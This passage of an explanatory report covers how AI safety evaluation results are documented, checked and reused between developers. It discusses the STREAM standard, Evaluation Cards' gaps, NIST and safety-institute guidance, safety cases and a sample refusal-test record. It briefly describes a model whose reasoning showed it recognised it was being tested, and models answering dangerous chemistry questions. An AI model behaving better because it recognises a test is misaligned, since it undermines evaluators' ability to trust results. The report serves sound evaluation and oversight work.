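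STREAM covers only the quality of the report. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as readers can see the flaws. A perfect STREAM score therefore cannot serve as a safety certificate.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), by three of STREAM's creators, applies STREAM to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. The paper counts 23 requirements, because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. Sixteen were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question and fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities. Individual tests met fewer requirements: one test in OpenAI's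 report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied, and no test in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than five of 19.

A missing detail about how a test was run can change the conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, when asked for one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1, though the question sets also differed slightly. A developer that used o1 as its reference model could have concluded from OpenAI's scores that o3 was no more capable, and from SecureBio's that o3 was more capable.

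### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on developers choosing to follow it. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group with more than 500 members, runs Evaluation Cards, which instead collects results that are already public and shows what is missing. Some of the data in Evaluation Cards comes from Every Eval Ever, a common format and public database that combines results from 31 evaluation formats, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

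*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) describes the first version, which covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and nearly 102,000 results. The system traces each score to the benchmark subset and scoring rule used. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH is based on a version called MATH-500.

For each score, the system checks whether the record contains enough settings to repeat the test, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the same score agree. For each benchmark, it also checks how much of the documentation exists. The main gaps were these:

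- Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum length of the model's answers was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.
- Every test of an agent lacked both its plan and its limits.
- The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark.

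Developers documented their own results least. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them. Some of this gap may come from the collection method, because the database may miss settings that a developer mentions in a long report.

The paper's figures on disagreement are harder to interpret. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The share falls to 7.2% when counted over all the pairs with more than one reporting party. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance.

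### Whether only 3% of scores are fully documented

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* states that only about 3% of scores have complete set-up documentation. This is slightly below the 3.5% implied by the June paper, in which 96.5% of combinations lacked at least one setting.

"Complete" is misleading, though, because the June check required only two settings for an ordinary test, the temperature and the answer length. Tests of agents also needed a named harness, a plan and limits. A score could pass without any record of the judge model's instructions, even though changing those instructions moved one model's failure rate by 20 percentage points in Zhang's experiment.

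The 3% is also out of date. By 11 November 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reported that 78% of results had at least one undisclosed item, so about 22% were complete. The collection had grown to 134,652 combinations, and the definition had changed. According to the Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, the check now covers eight items, including the harness, its version and the number of attempts. Some items apply only to certain tests, and any one of several settings can satisfy an item. When a record doesn't show whether the model was reasoning or acting as an agent, the check skips the items that depend on it.

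The rise from 3.5% to 22% therefore doesn't show that developers report more than they did in June. Neither list includes the judge's instructions or the safeguards in force, so B might be unable to interpret a refusal rate even if the result is among the 22%.

### Guidance from NIST and the safety institutes

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, is writing voluntary guidance on how to run the tests. Its AI centre, now called CAISI, published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts as choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, but no final version appears to have followed by late November.

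Other NIST documents cover related subjects. AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical models to estimate how difficult each question is and the sources of variation in scores. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft method for organisations that want to design tests around their own goals, with comments due by 6 October. On 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft, about measuring how much a model helps a person do something.

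In July, the international network of institutes finished its own guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the NIST draft and mainly covers automatically scored tests of what a model can do. Following it would improve B's evidence. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, the hosting provider, the exact version of the test code, all settings and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends that they keep the logs of both the tested model and the judge, and that they improve their prompts on one set of questions and report scores from another.

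To catch a faulty copy of a model, evaluators should check that early results roughly match the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This advice could backfire, because an evaluator who looks for errors only when the scores disagree will tend to reproduce the developer's mistakes. Someone checking Meta's 2024 hacking test this way would have found a similarly low score and stopped looking for errors.

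The guidance doesn't apply to A's 4% because it expressly excludes tests of refusals. It also excludes agents, expert testing, tests of tendency and the interpretation of results. The network's members have published separate advice. UK AISI summarises a Canadian paper that favours being open about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous test questions and details of jailbreaks. STREAM's outside statements would let B rely on these withheld details.

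ISO and IEC also published guidelines on testing AI in a 2020 technical report, TR 29119-11, but it sets no requirements. Parts of a newer series, 42119, were still in development in 2025, including one on red teaming. Neither the report nor the series appears to contain a method and pass mark that a laboratory could use to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It explains why anyone should consider the system safe, which even a well-documented score does not. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual structure in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test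 results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

B's safety case for its email assistant might look like this:

- **Main claim:** the assistant rarely helps customers commit crimes.
- **Supporting claim 1:** the model complies with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The evidence is A's test.
- **Supporting claim 2:** B's monitoring catches most accounts that keep trying. The evidence is B's own trial.
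- **Argument:** a criminal would have to get past both protections.
- **Assumptions:** B uses the version A tested, the requests on A's list resemble those of real criminals, and the two protections do not fail for the same reason.

B benefits from receiving the assumptions with the result. If A replaces the model, B can see that the first supporting claim no longer has evidence, while the second is unaffected. B can also reuse the part of A's safety case that concerns refusals without accepting A's main claim, which is about A's own product.

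Safety cases are hard to reuse for several reasons. Lee and colleagues note that developers use the same words differently, so one company's "robustness claim" may not mean what another's does. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had this trouble with the term "AI model". A safety case also assumes that the system stays as the developer described it, but a company that builds on another's model may not control its updates. There is also no agreed measure of how safe an AI system should be, so many cases argue only that a system is no worse than an existing one.

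Comparing models across developers becomes risky when each new model is judged against the previous one. Suppose developer A's model fails 4% of the time, and each of five later developers accepts a model up to one percentage point worse than the previous developer's. The fifth could release a model that fails 9% of the time without any developer breaking its own rule.

Lee and colleagues propose a registry for storing and updating approved safety cases, and tools for building and checking them. These would make reuse easier, but the definitions would still have to match.

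### A record for the 4%

The record below combines these requirements for A's test, with invented details.

| Field | Developer A's entry | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and limits | Complied with 4% of single harmful messages; no test of tools, long conversations or dangerous abilities | B reads a refusal rate as proof of general safety |
| Model | Snapshot of 1 March, with a hash of its weights | A's model name later points to a different model |
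| Service | A's own API, full precision, default reasoning effort | Another host or setting changes the behaviour |
| Surroundings | A's standard instructions, no tools, input filter off | B assumes protections or conditions that A did not test |
| Requests | Version 2 of a named list, 500 requests, none used in training | The list is easy or familiar to the model |
| Settings | Temperature 1, one attempt each, answers of up to 2,000 tokens | A second tester uses other settings, or short answers end before the harmful part |
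| Scoring | Named judge model, full instructions attached, partial answers count as failures | A and B count the same answers differently |
| Human check | People marked all 20 failures and a random 80 of the 480 refusals, and agreed with the judge each time | The judge is consistently too lenient |
| Result | 20 of 500; range 2.6% to 6.1% | B treats 4% as exact |
| Other runs | Plan registered on 20 February; an earlier snapshot failed 26 of 500 | A reports only its best result |
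| Test recognition | The model's reasoning mentioned a test on 60 requests; it failed one of those and 19 of the other 440 | The model behaves better because it recognises a test |
| Tester | A's own staff; signed by A's head of safety | B mistakes A's work for an independent test |
| Withheld details | The 20 successful requests; a government institute has seen them, and B can ask for them in confidence | A hides weak evidence by calling it sensitive |
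| Expiry | Tested 3 to 5 March; expires on 1 September | B relies on an old result |
| Status | Current; A will notify everyone who received the record of any correction | B keeps relying on a result that A has withdrawn |

STREAM already requires the version, the safeguards, the scoring method and the uncertainty. The network's guidance adds the host, the test code and any written signs that the model recognised the test. No standard discussed here requires an expiry date or a promise to notify recipients.

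The human check in this record is weaker than it looks. If the judge had wrongly marked 16 harmful answers as refusals, a random sample of 80 of the 480 refusals would include none of them about 5% of the time. The true failure count would then be 36 in 500, or 7.2%. At two minutes an answer, one person could read all 500 in about 17 hours, so B should ask A to do that.

### When B should accept the record

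No published standard appears to tell a receiving developer what to do with a complete record. A workable rule would have three grades.

| Grade | When it applies | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| Use as background | An important field is blank, the range crosses B's limit, or the record claims that the model lacks a very dangerous ability | Uses the result to decide what to test first, and runs its own tests |
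| Accept after a sample check | The record is complete and the whole range is within B's limit, but only A's staff ran the test or B's configuration differs | Marks A's saved answers with its own judge, reruns a sample in its own configuration, and tests whatever A did not |
| Accept outright | The record is complete, the whole range is within B's limit, B uses the same snapshot and configuration, and an independent tester B trusts got the same result with an agreed method | Runs no test before launch, but monitors the product and watches for corrections |

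A's record is thorough, but it qualifies only as background because the range of 2.6% to 6.1% extends above B's 5% limit. If A's model had failed 80 of 2,000 requests, the rate would still be 4%, but the range would end just under 5%, and B could accept the result after a sample check. Even then, the email assistant could not reach the third grade, because A tested the model without tools.

Reports of danger need a different rule. If A reports that its model completed a simulated attack, B can accept that at once for the version tested. But B should check a sample before using A's model as a reference for its own.

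Under the rule, a claim that a model lacks a very dangerous ability stays in the lowest grade, because failing to find the ability is weak evidence that it is absent. This doesn't apply to very weak models.

Under this rule, developers could accept few results outright today, because most tests lack an agreed method and few results are backed by an independent tester. A can still use the third grade to decide what to pay for, though companies might object that these gaps make it useless.

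### Thresholds, effort and withdrawal

In the example, B set the 5% limit itself. STREAM requires developers to explain which scores would worry them but lets each developer pick the scores. Evaluation Cards assigns no grades, and the network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. So two developers could publish equally complete records and draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

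A shared threshold needs a shared test, and some shared tests are appearing. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST began a programme in July that tests models on questions their developers never see and scores them all the same way. It starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI, which built it with CAISSI, has run about 30 frontier models on it. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but also stops B from judging whether they suit its product. Neither project appears to set a score that counts as safe.

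A model's dangerous abilities could be compared with human performance. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version than the model. A threshold based on human performance would therefore have to specify the exact version of the test as well as the score.

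The second gap is the lack of an agreed standard for search effort. STREAM requires developers to describe how they tried to draw out an ability, but it sets no minimum effort. The network's guidance leaves open which tasks an evaluator with little money should do first. A standard could set the number of expert days and attempts per task, specify the tools, and require access to a version of the model without refusals. It could also require a positive control like Kaur's, on a model known to have the ability. The standard would need regular revision as tools improve, and some developers would probably stop as soon as they reached the minimum. Even so, B could tell whether a result came from six weeks of searching or two days.

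The third gap is notice of withdrawal. Evaluation Cards has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still current, but nobody had filled it in as of June. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* says that anyone can report an error in the collection and that the project keeps versions of its corrections, but B would still have to check for corrections itself. A useful scheme would give every record a number, require A to keep a list of who received it, and require B to pass the notice on to any company that relied on B.

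Suppose A discovers in July that its judge had marked 11 partial answers as refusals. The corrected result is 31 failures in 500, or 6.2%. If A only updates its website, B could keep selling a product that has been over its limit since launch.
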